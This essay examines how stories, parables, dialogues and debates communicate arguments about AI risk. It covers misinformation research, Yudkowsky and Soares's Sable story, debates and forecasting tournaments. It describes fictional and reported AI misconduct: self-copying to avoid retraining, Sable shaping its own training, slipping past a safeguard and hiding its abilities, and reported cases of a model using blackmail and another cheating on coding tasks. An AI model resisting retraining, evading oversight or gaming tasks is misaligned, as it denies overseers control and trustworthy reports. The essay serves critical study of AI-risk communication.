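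The evidence that the effect lasts is stronger than the evidence that it grows. Different people answered at the two times, so the study did not observe any individual's belief increasing. The statistically significant result was a wider gap between true and false claims, which came partly from slightly higher agreement with the true ones. The increase for false claims alone was 0.27, only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Appel and Richter also did not measure whether readers had forgotten where the claims came from, the supposed cause of the growth.

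Other results give mixed support. Marsh and colleagues found that, after a week, the effects were strongest for facts that had also appeared on the first test, which suggests that practice helped keep the answers available. In most of the pooled experiments on persuasion by stories, effects held steady or declined. Still, two weeks after reading an invented story, people were less inclined to agree with basic facts about health and the world that the story had contradicted.

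### Is absorption to blame?

Fazio, Dolan and Marsh (2015), in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, tested whether readers learn these errors because absorption in a story, known as transportation, makes them lose touch with what they know. They placed the same kind of misleading references either in a story or in a list of sentences, matched on several features. Readers found the story more engaging, but in both experiments they learned more errors from the list.

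One explanation the researchers had considered for this is that people reading a story concentrate on how its events fit together, so they may pay less attention to a stray fact about an ocean. A list has no plot to distract them from that fact. The researchers also asked some people to fill in missing letters as they read, which draws attention to individual words. This increased the number of errors people learned from the story but made no difference with the list.

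So an invented statistic in an essay about AI may be at least as likely to mislead readers as one in a novel. But essayists are not supposed to invent statistics, while novelists and scenario writers have to invent a great deal. Absorption in a story might still affect beliefs that follow from the plot, such as how dangerous psychiatric patients are, because those beliefs don't depend on remembering one sentence. Fazio and colleagues tested only isolated facts.

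In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) put correct and incorrect information into realistic and unrealistic stories. Readers used less of the misinformation from the unrealistic ones, probably because a strange setting makes it easier to remember that a claim belongs to the story.

### What a reader might keep from a story about AI

None of these experiments used fiction about AI, so their results apply to it only by inference. Suppose that in a novel set in 2029, an experienced engineer called Ines shows a new colleague around a data centre. She explains that training can give an AI system a goal nobody intended, and that the centre's own system once copied itself elsewhere to avoid retraining. She then points to a large red lever and mentions that European law has required every data centre to have one since the Rotterdam incident. The point about training is sound, but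 the copying, the law and the incident are invented.

The reader will probably remember the copying best, especially if the rest of the plot depends on it, because people remember events with causes and consequences well from stories. If the novel makes the motive clear, the reader may also learn why a system might resist retraining. But the scene doesn't show how likely this is, so the reader could understand the mechanism and still badly misjudge the risk.

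The point about training and the claim about the law are harder to tell apart. Both are plausible, both come from an expert, and the plot doesn't depend on either, so a reader who accepts one has no particular reason to reject the other. Ines's expertise may also make readers more likely to accept her errors. In one experiment, readers repeated 53% of a narrator's false facts when she was knowledgeable and had an excellent memory, compared with 39% when she was careless and forgetful. Writers of AI fiction often rely on characters like Ines to explain the technology.

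People usually keep fact and fiction apart in memory. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) proposes three ways they do this. They can judge whether the content fits what they know about the world, remember where they learned it, or rely on a direct mental link between the memory and the idea of fiction. A specialist in European technology law could use the first method to dismiss the lever at once, but a newcomer to the subject would have to depend on the other two.

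Appel and Richter, summarising earlier research, note that readers can usually trace a fact to a story soon after reading it but become less accurate after a delay such as a week. Even an accurate memory of the source may not help much, since Marsh and colleagues' participants could know that an answer had been in the story and still believe that they had known it before. A month later, a reader might remember that Ines was a character in a novel but think the emergency levers are common knowledge, and so believe in a safeguard that does not exist.

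The invented details that seem most worrying are therefore the dull, plausible ones about laws, past incidents and technical limits. A reader is unlikely to think that Ines is real. The parable of the miller is also less likely to mislead readers than a dated scenario, because few people would take its sparrows and coins for facts about the world. A scenario set three years from now has to mix real companies and technology with invented events. Bartsch argues that fiction can be a vivid source of knowledge only if audiences can tell the truth in it from the fantasy. The readers who most need a realistic story to explain AI to them are also the least able to do that.

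## What does a written dialogue or parable add to an argument?

In a written dialogue, one speaker makes a claim, another objects, and the first has to answer the objection, amend the claim or give it up. If the objector also challenges the answer, readers find out what the claim depends on. Readers of a novel can miss a mistake because no character has a reason to object to it.

Suppose Ruth and Omar had gone on to discuss how developers could check that an AI system would accept shutdown. Ruth suggests testing it. Omar answers that a system planning to resist shutdown would behave well during the tests. "Only if it can tell a test from real work," Ruth replies, "and only if it cares what happens afterwards." The disagreement now depends on two narrower claims that researchers can investigate. An essayist could reach the same two claims, but most essayists answer an objection once and move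 on.

### Four older dialogues

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy doubles the sides. Socrates draws the result, and the boy sees that it covers sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries sides of three feet and gets nine. The reader watches a plausible idea fail, for reasons the boy could work out himself, before Socrates leads him to the right answer.

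Galileo used an objector to show where a common belief came from. In *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Simplicio defends the view that the Earth stands still. He is sure that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands behind the mast. When the others press him, he admits that he has never tried it and assumes that the authors he trusts did.

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), three characters dispute what people can know about God from the order in nature. None of them obviously loses, and scholars still disagree about which one speaks for Hume, so readers who want a verdict have to weigh the arguments themselves.

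In Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, published as a book in 1976, the objections change the claim. A class discusses a theorem that says that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a pupil proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some of the class deny that this is a proper solid, while others want to restrict the theorem or find the step in the proof that fails. They end up with a more precise theorem.

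### Do people learn by watching others talk?

In a 2008 study by the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues, students who watched a recorded physics tutoring session in pairs, while working on the problems themselves, learned about as much as the students who had been tutored. Those who watched alone learned less. In 2017, Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian reported that pairs who watched a tutor talking with a learner learned more than pairs who watched the tutor lecture. A likely reason is that the learner on screen made mistakes, which gave the watchers something to work out. Most people who read a dialogue about AI read it alone, so they may benefit less than these pairs did.

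Derek Muller, who makes the Veritasium science videos, tested the effect of mistakes more directly. In 2007, he and his colleagues showed 79 students of quantum mechanics either a lecture or a conversation in which a student voiced common misconceptions and a tutor corrected them. Those who saw the conversation scored 0.71 standard deviations higher on a test of concepts afterwards. But the conversation added a second speaker as well as the misconceptions, so either could have caused the difference.

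In 2008, Muller's team reported a larger experiment in which 364 first-year students watched videos about Newton's laws. This time, one version had a single speaker who stated the misconceptions and refuted them. This version worked about as well as the conversation, and both worked better than a plain lecture. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from raising the mistaken idea and explaining what is wrong with it, which an essayist can do too.

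These experiments measured understanding of Newton's laws, which physicists agree on, so the tutor was always right. Some objections to AI risk do rest on a misunderstanding, such as Ruth's remark that the system isn't alive. But many AI researchers, after long thought, believe that developers will find and fix problems as they go. A writer who gives both objections to the same confused learner presents the second as a beginner's mistake, when it is an open question.

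### The Rocket Alignment Problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is one of the best-known dialogues on AI risk. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it to explain why its researchers worked on abstract mathematics. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Alfonso thinks a pilot can keep the Moon in view and steer.

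Beth's colleagues are looking for a speed and angle at which an ideal cannonball would circle an airless, perfectly round Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, and that it is therefore alarming that nobody can solve it. The puzzle represents MIRI's work on AI systems that build successors with the same goals as themselves.

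Stated as plain premises, the argument is that anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve a much simpler version of it. Nobody can solve even simple versions of the problem of giving an advanced AI system a chosen goal. So nobody is close to solving the real problem, and the simple versions are a sensible place to start.

The drama supports the point about method. Readers know that orbits matter for reaching the Moon and that an imaginary cannonball is a good way to think about them, so they can see for themselves that useful theory may look nothing like the machine it will help to build. However, *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient.

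The drama does not support the claim that AI today resembles rocketry before Newton. Readers side with Beth because they know she is right about space, which is not evidence about AI. A different episode from the history of engineering would support Alfonso. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 after testing gliders outdoors and small wings in a home-made wind tunnel, years before anyone had a good mathematical theory of how wings produce lift.

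Alfonso's best suggestion is that pilots can correct course on the way. Beth replies that steering fins may stop working high up, and when he asks why, she puts the topic off. She is right about rockets, since fins need air to push against. The corresponding claim about AI, that developers will lose the ability to correct a system once it is capable enough, is one of the main points of disagreement about AI risk. The dialogue uses the fact about fins in place of an argument for that claim.

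Alfonso also never suggests launching some rockets and learning from the misses. When people suggest the equivalent for AI, MIRI answers that the first serious failure could kill everyone. Beth couldn't have given that answer without a much stranger story, because a rocket that misses the Moon harms hardly anyone.

Readers' comments show that the dialogue could explain MIRI's research without persuading readers of its value, and could also confuse them. One reader said it helped them properly understand for the first time why MIRI studied such puzzles. Another, who was just learning about MIRI's research, came away less convinced that the research was valuable. A third had not realised that the characters had no calculus, and found Beth's indirect answers annoying.

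### Parables as arguments by analogy

A parable about AI is an argument by analogy. Its author describes a case in which certain features lead to a certain outcome, and readers conclude that AI has the same features and will lead to a similar outcome. A real case is some evidence about how the world works, but an invented one is not, because its author chose the outcome. It can still test a reader's judgement, as philosophers' thought experiments do. A reader who finds a character's plan reckless has to explain why a similar plan for AI would not be.

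The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with an unfinished parable. Some sparrows decide that an owl would be a great help to them. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, wants to learn how to tame owls before they look for an owl's egg, but Pastus, an elder, answers that finding an egg will be hard enough, so taming can wait. Most of the flock flies off to search. The two or three birds who stay behind try to work out how to tame owls, and soon discover how hard this is without an owl to practise on.

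The fable illustrates an argument about companies that are trying to build something more powerful than people. They should learn how to control it first, because once it exists it may be too late to learn. The fable supports this advice, because almost anyone would call Pastus's order of work foolish if the danger is real. But it assumes the danger by using an owl. Everyone knows that owls eat small birds, so Scronkfinkle never has to argue that this one would. People domesticated wolves without first working out a theory of taming, so a fable about wolf cubs could make Pastus look sensible.

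Bostrom includes the strongest objection to his own side, which is that the cautious sparrows may not be able to learn much until they have an owl. He doesn't answer it in the fable.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, open most chapters with a parable and give the middle part of the book to a story about an AI called Sable. Nate Soares is MIRI's president. Their argument has roughly four premises:

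- Developers train AI systems without being able to choose reliably what goals the systems will have.
- Very few possible goals would lead a powerful AI to preserve a world of happy, free people.
- An AI much smarter than people could defeat any attempt to stop it.
- Developers will not be able to learn from the first serious failure, because it will kill everyone.

In one parable, intelligent aliens care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that most species would not choose homes with a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other things to want. For the same reason, they think most powerful AIs would not choose a future of happy, free people, and they compare this to predicting that a lottery ticket will lose.

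The aliens help support the claim that few goals favour people. A reader who finds their interest in stones absurd can see that human interests might look just as arbitrary to another kind of mind. But developers train AI systems toward a target, whereas a lottery draws at random. The bullseye is a small part of a pub wall, but we can't tell from its size alone how often a good darts player will miss it. A participant in the *IABIED Misc Discussion Thread*, named after the book's initials, made much the same objection, that a narrow target is easier to miss but this alone doesn't show that developers will miss it. Someone else replied that they will if they have no effective way to guide the AI, so the outcome depends on how well they can guide it.

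On that point, Yudkowsky and Soares use a real case, in which evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because it contained energy, and people later invented sweeteners with no calories. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that natural selection acts only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, while AI training adjusts the whole network directly. They compare training to upbringing instead. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too. To choose between these comparisons, readers need to know how AI training works and what it has produced so far.

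Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the question. They complain that the chapter on this premise contains an 800-word dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company, but almost no research on real AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares put most of their real examples in an online appendix, including an AI model that used blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and his co-authors answer that these behaviours look human rather than alien.

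The critics use parables too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's real goals, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison persuades because people have long experience of coworkers and know that hardly any would poison them, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that are much smarter than people. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about an analogy in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which dragons grow up and roast their owners. Since dragons don't exist, nobody can say whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

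### The Sable story

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains Sable, an AI that performs better the more machines it runs on. Sable works on mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 processors, and has more thoughts in that time than a person could have in fourteen thousand years. Because it develops a new way of thinking, a safeguard that worked on earlier models fails to trigger. Knowing that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, Sable repeats the thoughts it wants to keep so that training will strengthen them. It also chooses not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, to avoid attention. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Sable eventually kills off humanity with a laboratory-made cancer. The article calls the book's parables "Just So" stories and its argument urgent but "not well developed".

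Newcomers often ask how a computer program could kill anyone. The story needs only one believable route to answer them, and because it describes that route in detail, readers can look for mistakes in it. A participant in the discussion thread thought the way the story's AI, Sable, influenced its own training was a good example, but that security teams would easily trace its communications with its copies. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs an AI safety research group, doubted that a company would increase the number of machines so suddenly.

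In their online *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story is not a prediction, and that any particular path soon becomes very unlikely even when each choice in it looks plausible. For example, if ten steps each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all ten would happen only about 11% of the time. They claim that many different paths lead to the same end, and they include alternatives in the story to illustrate this.

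AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a 40-minute video retelling that changes how the story reaches its ending. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary language and runs as many separate copies, which makes it more like a scaled-up version of current systems. The retelling shows that the plot does not require big technical breakthroughs, but it is weak evidence that different paths lead to the same end, because the film-makers already knew the ending.

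Sable goes from manageable to unstoppable very quickly, which matters a great deal to the argument. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argues that if AI improved more gradually, developers would have more than one chance to get it right. She found only two sentences about this rapid progress in the book's introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky responded that the book's arguments do not depend on rapid progress. If Collier is right, the story assumes the premise that most needs a defence, and a reader absorbed in the plot could easily miss that.

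Reviewers disagreed about how clear the book is. Shlegeris called its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but remained unpersuaded by the book's main conclusion. A commenter on that review found the parables much easier to follow than Yudkowsky's earlier dialogues. Transformer's *Book Review* described the parables as often effective but "needlessly self-referential". *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* describes wanting a simple, clear version of the argument and mostly getting one. These opinions are weak evidence of how much a newcomer would understand, because nobody tested the reviewers' comprehension.

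### Writing Doom

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) gives its characters a natural reason to raise objections. A team of television writers has to make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) the villain of their next season, and a newcomer to the team knows about AI. To make the plot work, the writers need to know what the villain wants and how the heroes might beat it, so they ask the questions a curious viewer would ask, and none of them has to be foolish to do so.

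The film argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous if it had a goal that conflicts with human survival and enough ability to get its way, even if it were neither evil nor conscious. The setting helps with the point about evil, since viewers can see how a screenwriter's idea of a villain differs from a machine that simply pursues its goal. It cannot help with the point about ability, because the villain is as clever as the writers decide to make it. Whenever someone suggests a defence, the newcomer can answer that a superintelligence would have thought of it, and nobody can show otherwise.

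### When the author writes both parts

The main objection to written dialogues is that the author can make the opponent weak. Galileo said he named Simplicio after an ancient commentator on Aristotle, but the name also suggests a simpleton. He gave Simplicio an argument that Pope Urban VIII favoured, which probably hurt Galileo at his trial. Yudkowsky's Alfonso believes that the Sun circles the Earth. This has little to do with whether cannonball mathematics is useful, but it leads readers to trust Beth over him. Beth tells him three times, in nearly the same words, that he is assuming too direct a link between her research and real rockets, and each time he moves on to another misunderstanding.

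Weak opponents appear in essays too. Shlegeris thought that many of the counterarguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were naive, and that the book left most objections from better-informed people unanswered. He was unsure whether this was a mistake, because beginners may well raise the naive objections first.

Including an opponent and then refuting them can make an argument more persuasive. In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe pooled studies that compared one-sided messages with two-sided messages, which also present the opposing case. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they refuted the opposing case, and less persuasive if they merely mentioned it. The differences were small, with correlations below .1 in either direction. These results suggest that a writer who leaves a good objection standing, as Bostrom does, will be slightly less persuasive, but knowing the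 objection would still help a reader who wants to understand the argument.

Defeating a weak opponent may also protect the author's conclusion from better critics. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire found that people held on to a belief better under a strong attack if they had first seen weaker attacks on it refuted. This effect, which he called inoculation, works for false beliefs as well as true ones, so a reader who has watched Alfonso lose may be less open to a better-informed critic.

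Publishing a real debate prevents one author from controlling both sides. In 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated AI risk in writing on Discord, a chat service, with Soares as moderator. *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* contains the introduction to the published transcripts, which include running summaries by Ngo and Soares and later contributions from other researchers. Ngo could reject a bad analogy or return to a question that Yudkowsky had not answered, which an invented character can do only if the author allows it. But people in real conversations digress and rely on shared knowledge, so a newcomer may learn less from them than from a shorter invented exchange. In live debates, such as a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, speakers may also play to the audience.

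Another remedy is to let a real opponent approve the opposing character's lines. While drafting the *Dialogues*, Hume wrote to his friend Gilbert Elliot asking for anything that would strengthen Cleanthes, the character who argues that nature shows signs of design. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed the stricter standard that a writer should be able to state an opposing view so well that readers can't tell the writer from someone who holds it.

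Even careful and well-informed writers can fail to meet that standard without help. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the Ngo and Yudkowsky debate for a newsletter and sent them both the draft to check. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", because the points it described were his answers to Ngo's particular questions, and he would have made different points in answer to someone else's.

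## What happens when AI risk is argued aloud?

In a live discussion, people can object to what a speaker has just said, and the speaker has to answer on the spot. Organisers of a few such events have measured participants' opinions about AI risk before and after. At one, newcomers became noticeably more worried. In two longer projects, well-informed people argued for months and hardly changed their views. Almost all of these measurements are of persuasion, though one project also looked at whether each side could explain the other's case.

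### An evening's discussion

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want, because they learn from human writing.

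*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey in which attendees chose, before and after the event, one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

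| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

These averages treat each answer as the midpoint of its range. Someone who moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up counts as rising by 20 points, even if their estimate only went from 59% to 61%. The 12-point rise among the least familiar comes from nine people who moved up by about one range each. The experts' result is weaker still, because even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so.

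Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people with little familiarity. People whose estimates went up tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as feeling clearer about the issue. But nobody asked the audience to explain the argument or its best objection, and the drug experiment by Freeman and colleagues showed that a feeling of clarity is poor evidence of understanding.

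The survey had no control group, but the event probably did cause the rise, since little else could have changed people's minds in an hour. Without comparison groups, we can't tell whether the talk, the answers to objections or the mood of the room was responsible. The two people on stage also wrote the paper, and one of them had written the book. The survey was anonymous, but people who had just heard an hour of argument for a conclusion may still have felt they ought to say they had moved toward it.

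The sample is also unusual. Everyone had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and half already put the risk at around 50% or higher. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. About 180 people came, and 40 completed only the first survey. If those 40 were less impressed than the rest, the true rise was smaller. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, which may have changed some people's opinion of how much they had known beforehand.

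In the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023, four scientists who work on AI debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The share of the audience that agreed with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

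The swing may not be real. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for votes by email. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, points out that the number of replies is unknown. If 500 people replied, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of three points.

In a note a few days later, Munk Debates (2023) stated that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes show only the net change. The result would have been the same if 20% had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes. That is possible, since 92% had told the organisers beforehand that they were open to changing their minds. Kestin and Soares avoided this problem by matching each person's two answers.

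Von Wendt, who was already convinced of the danger, thought LeCun and Mitchell had the weaker arguments but an easier task. They could appeal to familiar ideas, for example that people have always feared new technology, while Bengio and Tegmark had to explain unfamiliar ones in a few minutes. Another person disagreed with von Wendt about which side argued better but still moved toward Bengio's position, mostly because they already knew all the points the sceptics made. These are only two people's impressions, but they suggest that an argument's novelty can matter as much as its strength.

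The two events used different questions, so their results are hard to compare. A likely reason the results differed is that Kestin was there partly to draw out Soares's case, whereas LeCun and Mitchell were trying to defeat their opponents' case.

### Months of argument between forecasters

An evening may be too short for a difficult subject. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament that lasted four months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, asked 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" to estimate the risks from various threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events over the next year or two. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

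*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. By the end of their discussions, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when nobody could check their forecasts for decades. They note that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That is weak evidence of bias, since someone with a sound theory of why advanced AI is dangerous would also expect most of the danger to come later. Better evidence is that the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was, a mistake the organisers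 could check.

Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation, that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. Scott Alexander thought even a clever person could not absorb that case in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions. One participant admitted being unprepared to defend the view that people were underestimating AI, having half forgotten that intelligent people disagreed with it.

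When these criticisms appeared in July 2023, the institute had already run a second project that could test them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023 in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, joined eleven people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The sceptics first read essays making the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

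The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median among the worried fell from 25% to 20%. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but mostly not in response to the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. Only one cited something that sounds like a point from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

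The definition of a catastrophe may have exaggerated the gap between the two sides. It covered extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which many people survive under permanent AI control. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they had moved some of the probability from catastrophe to AI takeover. But the two sides also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 32%, so they were not just disagreeing about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

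### Could each side explain the other's case?

This project is unusual because it examined whether participants understood the other side as well as whether they were persuaded. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all the participants for the three best arguments on each side. They found that each side's own arguments mostly matched its opponents' summary of them.

The worried participants could explain the sceptics' arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain the worried side's arguments that controlling an AI system's goals is technically difficult, that companies have reasons to be careless, and that systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist shutdown. By this measure, people can understand an argument about AI risk well and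 still reject it.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the worried side left out one of its claims, that survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. This is the reverse of the sceptics' own main argument, that extinction is improbable because it would require many separate failures. Much of the disagreement is about which description fits, and sceptics who haven't noticed the other side's version can't explain why their own might be wrong.

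The sceptics also gave the worried side an argument it seldom used, that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. This is a natural reason for concern for someone who thinks the risk is around 0.1%, but someone who thinks it is 25% doesn't need it.

Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged the summaries. Caplan's standard would have been stricter, since it requires that readers be unable to tell such summaries from the originals. Some participants thought the other side had misunderstood them, and the organisers accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

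### What would change their minds?

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the long-term risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33 of them.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The worried participants said they would be less worried if several more years of progress produced no such finding. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only slightly, from 22.7 points to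 about 21.5.

This is partly a matter of arithmetic. A consistent person's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by likelihood. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon put it above 1%, because that possibility alone would bring the average above 0.1%. In a more typical case, a worried person might put the risk at 25% and see a 20% chance of good news that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Without the good news, they should raise it to 29.7%. A question like this would be among the better cruxes the project found, but its answer would usually move the person by less than five points.

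The two groups also differed on which questions were most useful. The worried participants mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Evidence that reassured one group might therefore not sway the other. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds.

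The two groups had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought about what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

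The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the tournament's short-range forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters more than experts.

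Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks. Overall accuracy is only a rough guide to anyone's judgement about AI, because many of the questions concerned subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Even if the worried group correctly expected AI to improve quickly, it could still be wrong about whether AI will be dangerous.

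### Conversations with chatbots

Conversations can change some firmly held beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI chatbot then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Belief changed much less in a control group that discussed an unrelated subject with the chatbot.

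People might have been less defensive because they were talking to a machine, which belongs to no political party. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tests this idea and finds that the conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs among people who thought they were talking to a human. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed they were debating an AI did move further toward its position, but the researchers warn that this is only a correlation.

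Chatbots don't seem to be generally more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The individual results varied widely, and the models tested, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, are now far behind the best ones.

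Chatbots can produce relevant information quickly. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people talked with chatbots about political issues. The chatbots were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, and tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. But the training and instructions that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so this kind of persuasion fails the symmetry test.

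The people most committed to a conspiracy theory often resisted the chatbot. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on an analysis of the transcripts from Costello's experiment. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as gullible or naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues argue that surveys before and after a conversation miss how people judge what a chatbot tells them, including what kind of thing they think the chatbot is. These judgments may matter even more when the subject is AI, because the chatbot is then an example of the technology under discussion.

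Conspiracy theories are also an easier subject for this method, since most of them are about past events. If someone believes that a document proves a cover-up, the chatbot can explain what the document contains. A sceptic about AI risk wants to know what future systems will do, which nobody can look up. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also got answers to their own objections, in one-to-one calls with knowledgeable people, but they barely changed their minds.

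### Why do newcomers move more than informed people?

Newcomers may change their estimates because the arguments are new to them, because they feel more pressure to agree, or because they have no settled view to give up. The Harvard results fit all three explanations, but they are hard to explain by new information alone. If newcomers had only been learning what others already knew, their estimates should have moved toward those of people familiar with the arguments. Kestin and Soares found no clear relation between familiarity and estimates before the event, but afterwards less familiar people tended to give higher estimates than people who knew the arguments better.

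Perhaps the attendees who were more familiar with the case had reacted just as strongly when they first heard it, and had since come across good objections or calmed down. If so, the newcomers' estimates should fall over the following months, which a later survey could check.

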